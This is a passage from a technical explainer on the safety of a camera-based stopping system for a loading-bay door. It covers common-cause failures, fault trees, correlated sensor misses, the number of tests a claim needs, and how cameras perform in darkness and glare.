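The tree system's outputs are also linked more directly, because it uses the estimated distance only within the area that the network has marked as tree. An error in the outline therefore becomes an error in the distance. A door has the same weakness if its software measures distance only inside the outlines of people it has already detected. If it misses a person, it has no distance for them, so the second stopping rule can never correct the first. The owner can ask the supplier whether the software works this way.

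### What happens when researchers disturb the input

Most experiments on this subject use adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm alters an image to cause errors. The changes are usually too small for a person to notice. Such attacks are unlikely at a loading bay, but they show how far a disturbance can spread through a shared network.

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) attacked only the encoder, without using any information about the tasks that depended on it. Changing each pixel by at most two steps out of 255 made image classification fail in more than 97% of attempts on each of three encoders. One altered image could also harm captioning, image search, outlining and distance estimation when those tasks used the same encoder. Disrupting the encoder's attention did more damage to outlining and distance estimation,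 while disrupting its final description of the image did more damage to classification and search.

An older study found a benefit in sharing. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, trained 110 networks on pairs of tasks and attacked the main task of each. In 90 of them, the main task held up better than in a network trained for that task alone, and the average improvement over all 110 was about 10%. Their mathematical argument concerns attacks on all tasks at once. A change that increases the error of one task may reduce the error of another, so the effects partly cancel out. If there are M tasks and every pair responds to small changes with the same correlation ρ, their result simplifies to:

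vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

The calculated vulnerability of three unrelated outputs is 58% of that of a single output. It rises to 82% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 100% at a correlation of 1. The door's person and distance outputs depend on much the same edges and contrasts, so their correlation is probably well above zero.

The measurements from Mao and colleagues' joint attacks on street scenes matter more for safety than the average improvement:

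| | Outline score before attack (higher is better) | Outline score after | Distance error before attack (lower is better) | Distance error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 44.77 | 15.75 | 1.82 | 6.81 |
| One network for both | 46.53 | 16.01 | 1.78 | 6.08 |

The shared network did slightly better on every measure, yet both of its outputs collapsed together. Training on several tasks can make each output harder to disturb while leaving the outputs likely to fail at the same time. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that degrade a chosen output and leave the rest intact, so one working output doesn't prove that another is working.

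Bad weather is a more realistic test for a door's vision model. *RobuMTL* (Shaffee and Reda, 2026) added artificial rain, snow, fog, noise and blur to photographs and measured four outputs. Compared with separate networks trained on such images, separate networks trained only on clean photographs did 9.8% worse on average, and a single shared network trained on clean photographs did 11.5% worse. Leaving bad weather out of the training data therefore reduced performance far more than sharing a network did. It also weakened all four separate networks, so buying two networks gives limited protection if both were trained on the same fair-weather pictures.

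In one test with rain and fog together, the separate network for surface direction had an error of 105.9 degrees, no better than random guessing, while a shared network had an error of 23 degrees. The same shared network did slightly worse than a separate one at outlining objects. These results justify treating the shared layers and the training data as possible common causes of failure, even when the shared network is more accurate on average, but they don't show that shared networks are always more fragile.

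### The fault tree before and after

A fault tree starts from a harm and works back to the failures that could cause it. Here the harm is that the door closes on a person. With the old sensors, this happens if any of the following is true:

- The relay sticks.
- The power supply shared by both sensors fails while the motor keeps running.
- Both sensors miss the person:
  - the infrared sensor misses because it is dead, or the person stands still, or the air is as warm as skin; **and**
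  - the ultrasonic sensor misses because it is dead, or the person is outside its cone, or soft clothing absorbs the sound.

With the camera, the tree looks like this:

- The relay sticks.
- Both outputs indicate a clear path:
  - the person output is wrong because of an error in its own head, or because of any of the eight causes in the first table; **and**
  - the distance output is wrong because of an error in its own head, or because of any of the same eight causes.

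A cut set is a combination of failures that causes the harm but would not if any one of them were absent. In the old door, failure of either the relay or the power supply is a cut set on its own. The door also has nine cut sets that are pairs, because any of the three infrared causes can combine with any of the three ultrasonic ones. Four of these pairs, such as a person standing still outside the cone, involve no broken part.

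The new tree still appears to require two failures, since both outputs have to be wrong. But the eight shared causes occur in both branches. Write P for an error in the person head, D for an error in the distance head and C for any of the shared causes. The condition for a missed detection is then:

(P or C) and (D or C) = (P and D) or C

A single occurrence of C satisfies both sides, so C alone is now enough to cause the failure. The new door has one pair left, P with D, and nine single failures (the eight shared causes and the relay). Anyone who draws a separate box for "condensation" under each output, as if these were two events, would still count them as a pair and miss that condensation is now a single failure.

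The number of cut sets doesn't show how dangerous the door is, because it doesn't account for how often each event happens. A single failure may be very rare, while someone may stand still outside the ultrasonic cone every day. The list of cut sets is most useful for deciding where to act first. For example, a complete power failure at the camera is harmless if the controller stops the door whenever it receives no signal.

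Fault trees also handle partial failures poorly. A thin film of condensation might hide a worker in navy but not one in a yellow vest, yet the tree can only represent the film as present or absent. Werling and colleagues find fault trees useful early in a design but often too crude later, because the trees rely on yes-or-no variables and may not handle common causes well. The researchers switch to Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. At the door, such a diagram would link the amount of condensation to the chance of an error in each output.

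### Causes that different sensors still share

If the owner keeps the ultrasonic sensor alongside the camera, most of the nine single failures become pairs again, because neither dim light nor a bad label affects an echo. Even very different sensors can share causes, however, and Possenti and colleagues' catalogue of faults in cameras, lidar and radar helps to find them. It groups the faults into five categories by origin. Their software has 94 routines, each of which alters recorded data to imitate the symptoms of a fault:

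| Category | Meaning | Example | Camera routines | Lidar routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A part breaks or ages | Cracked lens | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Something outside disturbs the signal or the sensor | Mud on the window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | The settings that relate the sensor's data to the real world are wrong | Knocked mounting | 4 | 2 | 3 |
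| Software | The sensor's own firmware or processing goes wrong | Wrong time stamp | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | Faults of different kinds interact | Cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

Combining different kinds of sensors works best against environmental faults that affect only one of them. Low sun may blind a camera, for example, while a radar keeps measuring distance. Software faults are a bigger problem because they corrupt or delay the data before the system combines it. If the camera's pictures arrive half a second late, the system compares the current radar reading with an old picture, and a walking person appears in two places.

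Every sensor can appear to work despite a calibration fault. Suppose a forklift knocks the camera's bracket, and the area that the software treats as the doorway moves 30 centimetres to one side. The picture is sharp and the ultrasonic sensor works, but the two no longer cover the same piece of floor. Giving more weight to the sensor with the clearer signal doesn't help, because both signals are clear. The system needs a separate alignment check, such as checking that a mark on the floor always appears at the same point in the picture.

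Checks designed for one fault at a time can miss synergistic faults, partly because the symptoms can resemble ordinary clutter. The faults that combine can also come under different safety standards. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, covers the cracked lens. ISO 21448, which covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but not well enough, applies to the condensation. If separate teams apply the two standards, both may overlook the combination.

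In this part of their work, Possenti and colleagues make an argument about how systems combine data, but they did not measure how often such faults defeat redundancy. They also haven't calibrated the severity levels in their software against real damaged sensors. Their catalogue leaves out errors of the learned model, so someone who used it as a complete checklist for the door would miss the shared layers and the training data.

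Different sensors can also miss the same object when nothing is broken. Werling and colleagues give the example of a stationary object, such as a stopped car. Radar and lidar algorithms sometimes have trouble separating such an object from the background, so both sensors may miss it at once. They give no failure rates for this example, but the simplified braking system they describe elsewhere in the paper shows the consequences. That system has a radar, a lidar and a camera channel, and it brakes when at least two of them request it. If the radar and lidar both miss a stopped car, the system won't brake, even if the camera detects the car perfectly. Every cut set among the sensors is a pair, but here a single circumstance causes both sensors in the pair to miss the car.

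Their remedy is to estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous situation, such as encountering a stationary object, instead of averaging over all traffic. The door's owner can do the same for people who are standing still, crouching or carrying a large box.

A fallback can share a cause with the failure it is meant to handle. In another of their examples, a car loses control of its steering on a slippery road, and the emergency stop then works poorly because the slippery road also reduces braking. At the loading bay, switching on the lamps is a sensible response to a dark picture, but they won't come on if the picture is dark because their fuse has blown.

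Some shared causes appear only when two conditions occur together, and testing one condition at a time can miss them. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data for a sensor that detects a car partly blocking the lane. In the simulation, the car's angle had no effect at low speed and a large effect at high speed. Changing one factor at a time, with speed kept low while the angle varied, revealed no significant effect after 100 runs. Testing all 16 combinations of four factors revealed the angle's effect in only 96 runs. They also advise keeping a factor with a weak effect if it influences several channels, since it can still make them fail together.

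For the door, a first plan of this kind could vary the light (daylight or dusk), the window (clean or misted) and the clothing (a yellow vest or a navy jacket). The owner should repeat each of the eight combinations several times. The camera might detect the navy jacket at dusk through a clean window and in daylight through a misted one, but miss it at dusk through a misted window.

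## Estimating how much protection is lost

A fault tree lists the events that can let the door close on someone, but not how often they happen. The old infrared and ultrasonic sensors fail to protect a person only if both miss them. To protect people equally well, the camera's miss rate has to be as low as the rate at which both sensors miss the same person, which can be far lower than either sensor's own miss rate.

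### The probability that both channels miss

Suppose each of two channels misses a fraction p of the people under the door. Let X₁ be 1 when the first channel misses someone and 0 when it doesn't, and define X₂ in the same way for the second channel. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the probability of a joint miss. Subtracting p², the product of the separate averages, gives the covariance. Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p), the variance of each channel, gives the error correlation ρ, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly the channels tend to miss on the same occasions. Rearranged, this becomes

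P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the result for independent channels. Because p² is very small when misses are rare, even a slight correlation makes the second term much larger than the first. The table assumes that each channel misses one person in 1,000 and that someone is in the path of the closing door ten times a day. The door does not hit everyone the channels miss, because people usually step aside.

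| Error correlation | Joint misses per million people | Average time between joint misses | How much better than one channel a single model must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 274 years | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 25 years | 91 times |
| 0.6 | 600 | 5½ months | 1.7 times |

Replacing the old sensors with one model is harder to justify when their failures are less correlated. A camera that misses one person in 2,000 would do better than the pair in the last row, but it would miss people 500 times as often as the pair in the first row.

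Dividing the formula by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the probability that the second channel misses someone the first has missed. With one miss in 1,000, this is 1.1% at a correlation of 0.01 and 60% at 0.6. When misses are rare, the correlation is therefore roughly the chance that the backup fails when it is needed. A correlation of zero means the channels are fully independent, because each has only two possible results. The correlation can fall only slightly below zero when misses are rare. At one miss in 1,000, its minimum is about −0.001, at which the channels never miss together.

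If the channels have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When two channels have very different miss rates, a moderate correlation between their misses can be the highest possible. With miss rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100, ρ cannot exceed about 0.31. At that value, the weaker channel misses everyone the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

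The formula also applies to the new door's person and distance outputs, if either one alone can stop the door. Nobody has measured the correlation between their misses, but it will probably be high because they share a camera and encoder. If it is 0.9, the distance output would detect only about one in ten of the people the person output missed.

### Why separately built channels miss the same people

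Two channels can be correlated even if they share no parts and their designers never speak. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this with a thought experiment about programmers who all write the same program separately. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of their programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

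P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance of the difficulty can't be negative, so the result is never better than independence, and it equals independence only if every input is equally hard. The formula for shared encoders rests on the same inequality but averages over encoders instead of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the inequality with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If each condition applies half the time, each coin lands tails on half of all tosses, but both land tails on 26% of them instead of the 25% that independent coins would give.

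The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose that on 1% of occasions, such as dusk with a misted window, each of two separately built camera channels misses 9% of people, while on all other occasions each misses 0.01%. Then:

- average miss rate of each channel: 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.001
- joint miss rate: 0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.000081

Each channel still misses about one person in 1,000, but both miss the same person 81 times in a million, about 81 times as often as independent channels would. The correlation between their misses is only 0.08. Almost all the joint misses fall on the difficult 1% of occasions. If the controller could recognise those occasions and hold the door open, the joint miss rate on the rest would be one in 100 million.

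Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects systems that take a majority vote. They had no data on difficulty, so they assumed a distribution they considered reasonable, in which a single program failed on two inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs then failed about 100 times less often than one program, compared with more than 100,000 times less often if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough with independent failures. On inputs that most programs get wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. A door that stops whenever either channel detects someone avoids that problem, though each extra channel adds false alarms.

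Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to channels built by different methods. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two channels built with different methods can fail together less often than if they failed independently. The analysis shows that different design decisions are likely to lead to different failures. For some systems that need only one working channel, it is also possible to calculate the best way to distribute the differences, but no simple rule of this kind was found for two-out-of-three votes.

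Suppose the camera and the ultrasonic sensor at the door each have the miss rates from the last example, but no occasion is difficult for both. They then miss together 0.19 times in a million, about a fifth of the independent figure. If just a tenth of the difficult occasions coincide, the joint rate rises to 8.3 in a million. A worker in a thick black fleece at dusk might be hard for both sensors to detect, because the fabric is hard to see and absorbs sound. Looking for a few occasions that are hard for both sensors is therefore more useful than counting the ways they differ.

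### What happened when 27 people wrote the same program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Working separately, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

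Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs. At least two actually failed on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Some pairs failed together far more often than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 more, a correlation of 0.59. Another Irvine program failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same input as any Virginia program. An average correlation from other projects is therefore a poor guide to the two channels an owner has bought.

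The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. Annotators who all overlook crouching people would be making the same kind of shared mistake.

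The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, and some of his former students blamed the result on a casual development process, classroom programmers and too little testing. They reported that similar errors had been rare in their own experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. In the newer UCLA experiment, researchers had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, and quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Researchers in a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

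Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics is convincing on independence. A stricter process may still reduce joint failures, as the critics argued, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that nobody had compared development processes on the same problem. Lyu, who had been one of the critics, still described fault correlation as a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005).

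Using several versions still reduced failures in the experiment. Groups of three of the programs, deciding by majority, failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. That rate is about 17 times lower, but it would have been about 0.0001% if the programs had failed independently.

Testing can make channels more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. If the owner tests two channels on the same pictures and corrects every miss, the remaining misses are those the pictures didn't reveal, and both channels may share them. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests to avoid this. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper,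 as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Two versions written by the same language model could well share its mistakes.

### The beta factor

Industrial safety engineers usually work with a related number, the beta factor, which IEC 61508 uses to allow for common cause failures of hardware. Beta (β) is the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that also affect the other channel. If each channel is out of action with probability p, the probability that both are is roughly

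(1 − β)²p² + βp

When p is small, β has almost the same effect as ρ. With p at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, both channels are out of action about 51 times in a million.

Joint failures are usually too rare for engineers to measure β directly. The standard therefore provides a checklist for scoring precautions such as separate cabling, different technologies and trained maintenance staff. For a pair of sensors, the score gives a β between 1% and 10%, which assessors use in certification.

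Suppose each of the door's old sensors fails once in 50 years on average, and the owner tests both every January. The chance that a given sensor has failed rises from zero after the test to about 2% by the end of December, and averages 1%. If the sensors fail independently, both are out of action 0.013% of the time. This is more than the 0.01% found by multiplying the averages, because both are most likely to have failed late in the year. Eckhardt and Lee's effect works the same way, with difficulty in place of time. If the owner tests one sensor in January and the other in July, the figure falls to about 0.008%. A β of 5% adds 0.05 percentage points, so common causes matter more here than the timing of the tests.

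When two outputs come from one camera, the β for camera hardware is 100%. Even with two cameras, a β from the checklist leaves out much of the risk, because it covers only equipment faults. Two working cameras side by side can both miss a worker in a navy jacket at dusk.

### How many tests a claim needs

If a system's true miss rate is p, it gets through N independent tests without a miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN). To keep the chance of such a lucky pass below α, the owner needs

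N ≥ −ln(α) / p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the rule becomes N ≈ 3/p. For 99% confidence, it becomes N ≈ 4.6/p. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives 4,600 tests without a failure for 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

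At the door, showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 staged tests, or 50 hours at one test a minute. Showing a rate of one in a million would take three million tests, or almost six years without a break. The tests must also resemble real use, and each must be a separate occasion. Ten pictures of the same person under the door, taken within one second, count as one test.

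*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to distance. ISO 21448 gives an example for automatic emergency braking. If the highest acceptable rate is one unjustified braking per million kilometres, a car has to drive three million kilometres without one to pass at 95% confidence. A single unjustified braking fails the test. The test must not be extended to get a better result, because that increases the chance that an unsafe system passes. An owner who wants to tolerate one miss has to decide this in advance and run about 4.7/p tests instead of 3/p.

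The number of people missed per year is the number of times a year that someone is under the closing door multiplied by the probability of a miss, so the owner can estimate the two factors separately. A simple counter can measure the first, and staged tests can estimate the second. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the allowed chances of error in the two estimates add up, so two results at 97.5% confidence support a combined claim at 95%.

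### The case for validating each channel separately

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance camera supplier Mobileye, proposes redundancy as a way to avoid such large tests. Its target is at most one dangerous sensing error per billion hours of driving, which would take about a billion hours of data to confirm directly. The paper proposes three subsystems based on different technologies, with the car responding to a danger when at least two detect it.

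Their argument doesn't need full independence. It assumes that for any two subsystems

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

for some modest number c. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to false alarms, which makes 6cp² in total. If c is close to 1, each subsystem needs an error rate of only about one in 100,000. Engineers can then test each one on around 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

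Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support the assumption with examples rather than measurements. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but hardly affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog, whereas lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. Cases such as the stopped car, which radar and lidar can both miss, count against the assumption.

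The saving depends on c staying small as the subsystems improve. But c is about 1 + ρ/p, where ρ is the correlation, so if ρ stays fixed while p shrinks, c grows. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the bound requires each subsystem to err no more than once in 60 million examples, which takes 600 times as much data as the original estimate. We can also expect c to grow because, as engineers fix the common problems, the remaining misses concentrate on fewer occasions. If all misses fall on a fraction h of occasions that are equally hard for both subsystems, c equals 1/h, so c grows as h shrinks.

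### Why low correlation is so hard to prove

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) applies the same idea to German traffic figures. Even on favourable assumptions, showing directly that automated perception is sufficiently safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent subsystems would reduce the number of images needed to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

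They derive the formula for joint misses and point out that, for small p, it is close to ρp + p². Redundancy therefore saves as much data as independence promises only if ρ is about as small as p. Proving that takes data too. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N pairs of results has a standard error of about 1/√N. If t is the highest joint miss rate the owner will tolerate, each channel may miss √t of the time, so ρ has to be no larger than about √t as well. This gives

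N ≈ z² / t

where z depends on the confidence required and is about 1.64 for 95%. At the door, with t at one in a million, the owner would need 2.7 million paired tests, almost as many as the three million for testing the pair directly. In that many tests, two independent channels would miss together only two or three times.

To show that the ultrasonic sensor misses at most 10% of the people the camera misses, the owner needs 29 people the camera missed, and the ultrasonic sensor must have detected all of them. If the camera misses one person in 1,000, finding 29 takes about 29,000 tests. The result supports the claim that at most one person in 10,000 is missed by both sensors, which the owner could have shown directly with about the same number of tests, 30,000.

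The owner can collect the 29 misses faster by staging situations in which the camera often misses people, such as when someone wears a navy jacket at dusk. But the result would apply only to misses of that kind, and would not show whether both channels miss children, for instance.

### How correlated networks were in practice

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between small networks that classified either handwritten letters or tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained the networks in pairs and varied whether the two had the same training images, the same architecture and the same method for setting their initial values.

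| Training images | Correlation, handwritten letters | Correlation, small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate for each network | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial values had almost no effect on the correlation between the two networks' errors. Using separate training images reduced it more, but it remained above 0.5. The correlation was close to 1 for images on which both networks were most confident, and fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 for those on which they were least confident. Some of the confident joint errors may come from wrong labels, which would make two correct networks appear to fail together. Even so, high confidence in both networks did not indicate that their errors were independent.

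The researchers then penalised a pair of networks during training for making the same errors. A mild penalty reduced the correlation between their errors to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point. An extreme penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but this was of little use because the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

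Giving the networks different views worked better. When five networks each received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their average correlation was 0.24 without any penalty. The views represented different sensors, although they all came from the same data.

These were toy datasets, and the networks misclassified 9% to 34% of the letters and photographs, a far higher error rate than a safety system could have. The results show that separate training does not guarantee independence, but they don't provide a value of ρ for a door. Choi and colleagues' correlations between heads given the same medical images don't provide one either, because they describe how outline quality varied from case to case, not how often two heads both missed something. Measurements of ρ for a camera paired with an ultrasonic or infrared sensor are hard to find. Until some are available, the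 owner can calculate the joint miss rate with a low and a high correlation, such as 0.01 and 0.6, and see whether the decision changes.

### Models for three or more channels

With more than two channels, one correlation no longer determines the result, and the owner needs a model of how the misses are distributed. Betschinske and colleagues describe two models that earlier researchers applied to redundant sensors in cars. The binomial model assumes that n channels miss independently, each with probability p, so the probability that exactly k of them miss is

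P(k miss) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k channels out of n.

The beta-binomial model allows for misses being more likely on some occasions than on others. Each occasion has its own miss probability q, drawn from a beta distribution between 0 and 1, and all the channels then miss independently with that probability. Two parameters, a and b, set the shape of the distribution. The average miss rate p is a/(a + b), and the correlation ρ between any two channels' misses is 1/(a + b + 1). Under this model, the probability that two channels both miss is exactly p² + ρp(1 − p). The beta distribution is unrelated to the beta factor.

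The next table shows the results per million people when each channel misses one person in 1,000.

| Error correlation | Both of two channels miss | All three channels miss | At least two of three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binomial) | 1 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 0.01 (beta-binomial) | 11 | 0.23 | 33 |
| 0.6 (beta-binomial) | 600 | 450 | 900 |

At a correlation of 0.6, adding a third channel reduces joint misses only from 600 to 450. A majority vote of three such channels is barely better than a single channel, which misses 1,000.

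The beta-binomial model treats all channels as interchangeable, which doesn't suit a door with two camera outputs and an ultrasonic sensor, because the camera outputs are much more like each other than like the ultrasonic sensor. The shape of the beta distribution is also an assumption, and it affects the result. In the earlier example with 1% difficult occasions, three channels would all miss together 7 times in a million, whereas a beta distribution with the same average and correlation gives 12.

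Betschinske and colleagues rate the use of redundancy as easy to quantify, but warn that its validity depends on finding every failure the channels share. They say the analyst should have full access to the system's internals, which a door owner will rarely get from a supplier. None of the ten methods they examined for reducing testing could fully replace tests in real use.

### An estimate for the loading-bay door

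The old sensors didn't all cover the same people, so we need to estimate the lost protection separately for each situation. Suppose each sensor misses one person in 1,000 in situations where it can detect people, and the infrared and ultrasonic sensors' misses are independent in situations where both can detect people. The shares of people in each situation are invented.

| Situation under the door | Share of people | Old pair's miss rate | Camera's miss rate, lamps on |
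|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through the ultrasonic cone | 60% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Walking outside the cone | 35% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Standing still inside the cone | 4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Standing still outside the cone | 1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| All people | 100% | 1.04% | 0.1% |

In good light, the camera misses about a tenth as many people as the old pair, because the old pair misses everyone who stands still outside the cone. If the camera misses 30% of people in the dark, it still misses fewer people overall as long as no more than about 3% of people pass under the door in the dark. The owner can measure the share who pass in the dark before deciding.

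The result also depends on which old door the owner compares the camera with. If a second ultrasonic sensor covered the rest of the opening, two sensors could always detect someone walking and one could detect someone standing still. The old system would then miss 51 people in a million, about a twentieth of the camera's miss rate even with the lamps on.

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 increases the overall miss rate of the door's original pair of sensors only from 1.04% to 1.08%, because most misses happen where only one sensor, or neither, can detect anyone. With the extra ultrasonic sensor, the same change raises the rate from 51 to about 620 in a million. The owner should therefore look for gaps in coverage first, and measure correlation only where two channels cover the same people.

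## Testing the camera and model under occlusion and difficult light

The estimate for the loading-bay door assumed that the camera misses one person in 1,000 with the lamps on and 30% of people in the dark. The owner now needs to measure both rates. Most published tests are of car cameras, which view tens of metres of road, while the door's camera points down at a floor about four metres away. The owner can use the car results to choose which conditions to test first, but not to work out the door's miss rate.

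### Too little light

The number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly by about its square root. Suppose a navy jacket reflects 10% less light than the floor. If each pixel collects 10,000 photons from the floor, the jacket is 1,000 photons darker and the random variation is only about 100, so the outline is clear. If each pixel collects only 100, the difference and the variation are both about 10, so the outline is hard to distinguish. A longer exposure collects more light, but someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 5.6 centimetres in a 25th of a second, which blurs the outline.

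Networks given dark pictures tend to miss people rather than report people who aren't there. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors only on clear daytime pictures and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night. They measured mean average precision, which rises with both the share of objects a detector finds and the share of its reports that are correct. At night, this score fell by 50% to 63% averaged over cars, buses, lorries and people, and by 35% to 49% for people alone. The network with the best daytime score found 55% of people on clear days and 36% at night, while the share of its "person" reports that were correct went from 75% to 74%.

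Street pictures contain many small, distant pedestrians, so a door's camera should do much better than this. The night pictures also came from a different collection, which may account for part of the drop. Performance would probably drop less with a network trained on night pictures, so the owner should ask the supplier how many were used in training. The old infrared and ultrasonic sensors would have worked as well at night as by day.

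The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, gave only four of the first 23 vehicles its top rating in a nighttime test of automatic braking for pedestrians (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022). More than half earned a basic score or no credit. IIHS now requires better pedestrian crash prevention for its highest award.

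In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the US motoring organisation AAA drove four recent car models towards a dummy crossing an unlit road. Each car made five runs at 40 kilometres an hour on low beams. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of the 20 runs, whereas the 2019 versions of the same models had hit it in all 16 of theirs. The Toyota Camry avoided it in all five runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Honda Accord in two and the Chevrolet Malibu in one.

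Tesla builds the Model 3 without radar, so its result shows that cameras alone can be enough to brake for a pedestrian lit by headlights. But the car braked late, starting 3.2 metres from the dummy on average, compared with 13 metres for the Camry. When it avoided the dummy, it came within 26 to 46 centimetres. Testing only in conditions that seem difficult would not have revealed how it performed in daylight with the dummy in ordinary clothes, when it warned the driver in all five runs but never applied the automatic brakes. It hit the dummy twice, at about 26 kilometres an hour, and missed it three times only because the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator.

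### Glare

A bright light drives the pixels around it to their maximum value, so that part of the picture shows no detail. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens, brightening the rest of the picture and reducing contrast in dark areas. The network may then miss a person or mistake a reflection for an object.

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera to confirm obstacles that radar has already detected. In the evening it confirmed every real obstacle, but only 27% of its confirmations were correct, compared with 77% in controlled daytime tests. Street lamps and reflective surfaces caused false alarms by adding edges to the picture. At the door, similar errors would cause needless stops, and staff might eventually switch the system off.

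The position of the glare can matter as much as its strength. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, took 688 recorded driving scenes with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian in the car's path. They added glare or dirt to the images, either over that road user or at the same height on the opposite side of the image. They then checked whether a driving model's planned path would hit the road user. For one model, AutoVLA, it would have done so in 16.1% of scenes with clean images, 19.9% with moderate glare over the road user, and 15.7% with the same glare on the opposite side.

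A second model, Qwen-Drive, reacted differently. It planned a slower path when strong glare covered the road user, and its collision rate didn't rise significantly. When moderate glare came from the side, it planned a slightly faster path, and its collision rate rose by 2.8 percentage points. The owner should therefore test with headlights shining both behind a person and beside them. The ultrasonic sensor would have worked in either kind of glare, and so would the infrared sensor if its filter blocked visible light. The photocell would not have worked, but it did not control the door.

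### Reflective clothing

Retroreflective strips send light back towards its source, which makes the wearer stand out to a driver sitting just above the headlights. In a camera's picture, the strips can appear as separate bright bars that don't resemble a person.

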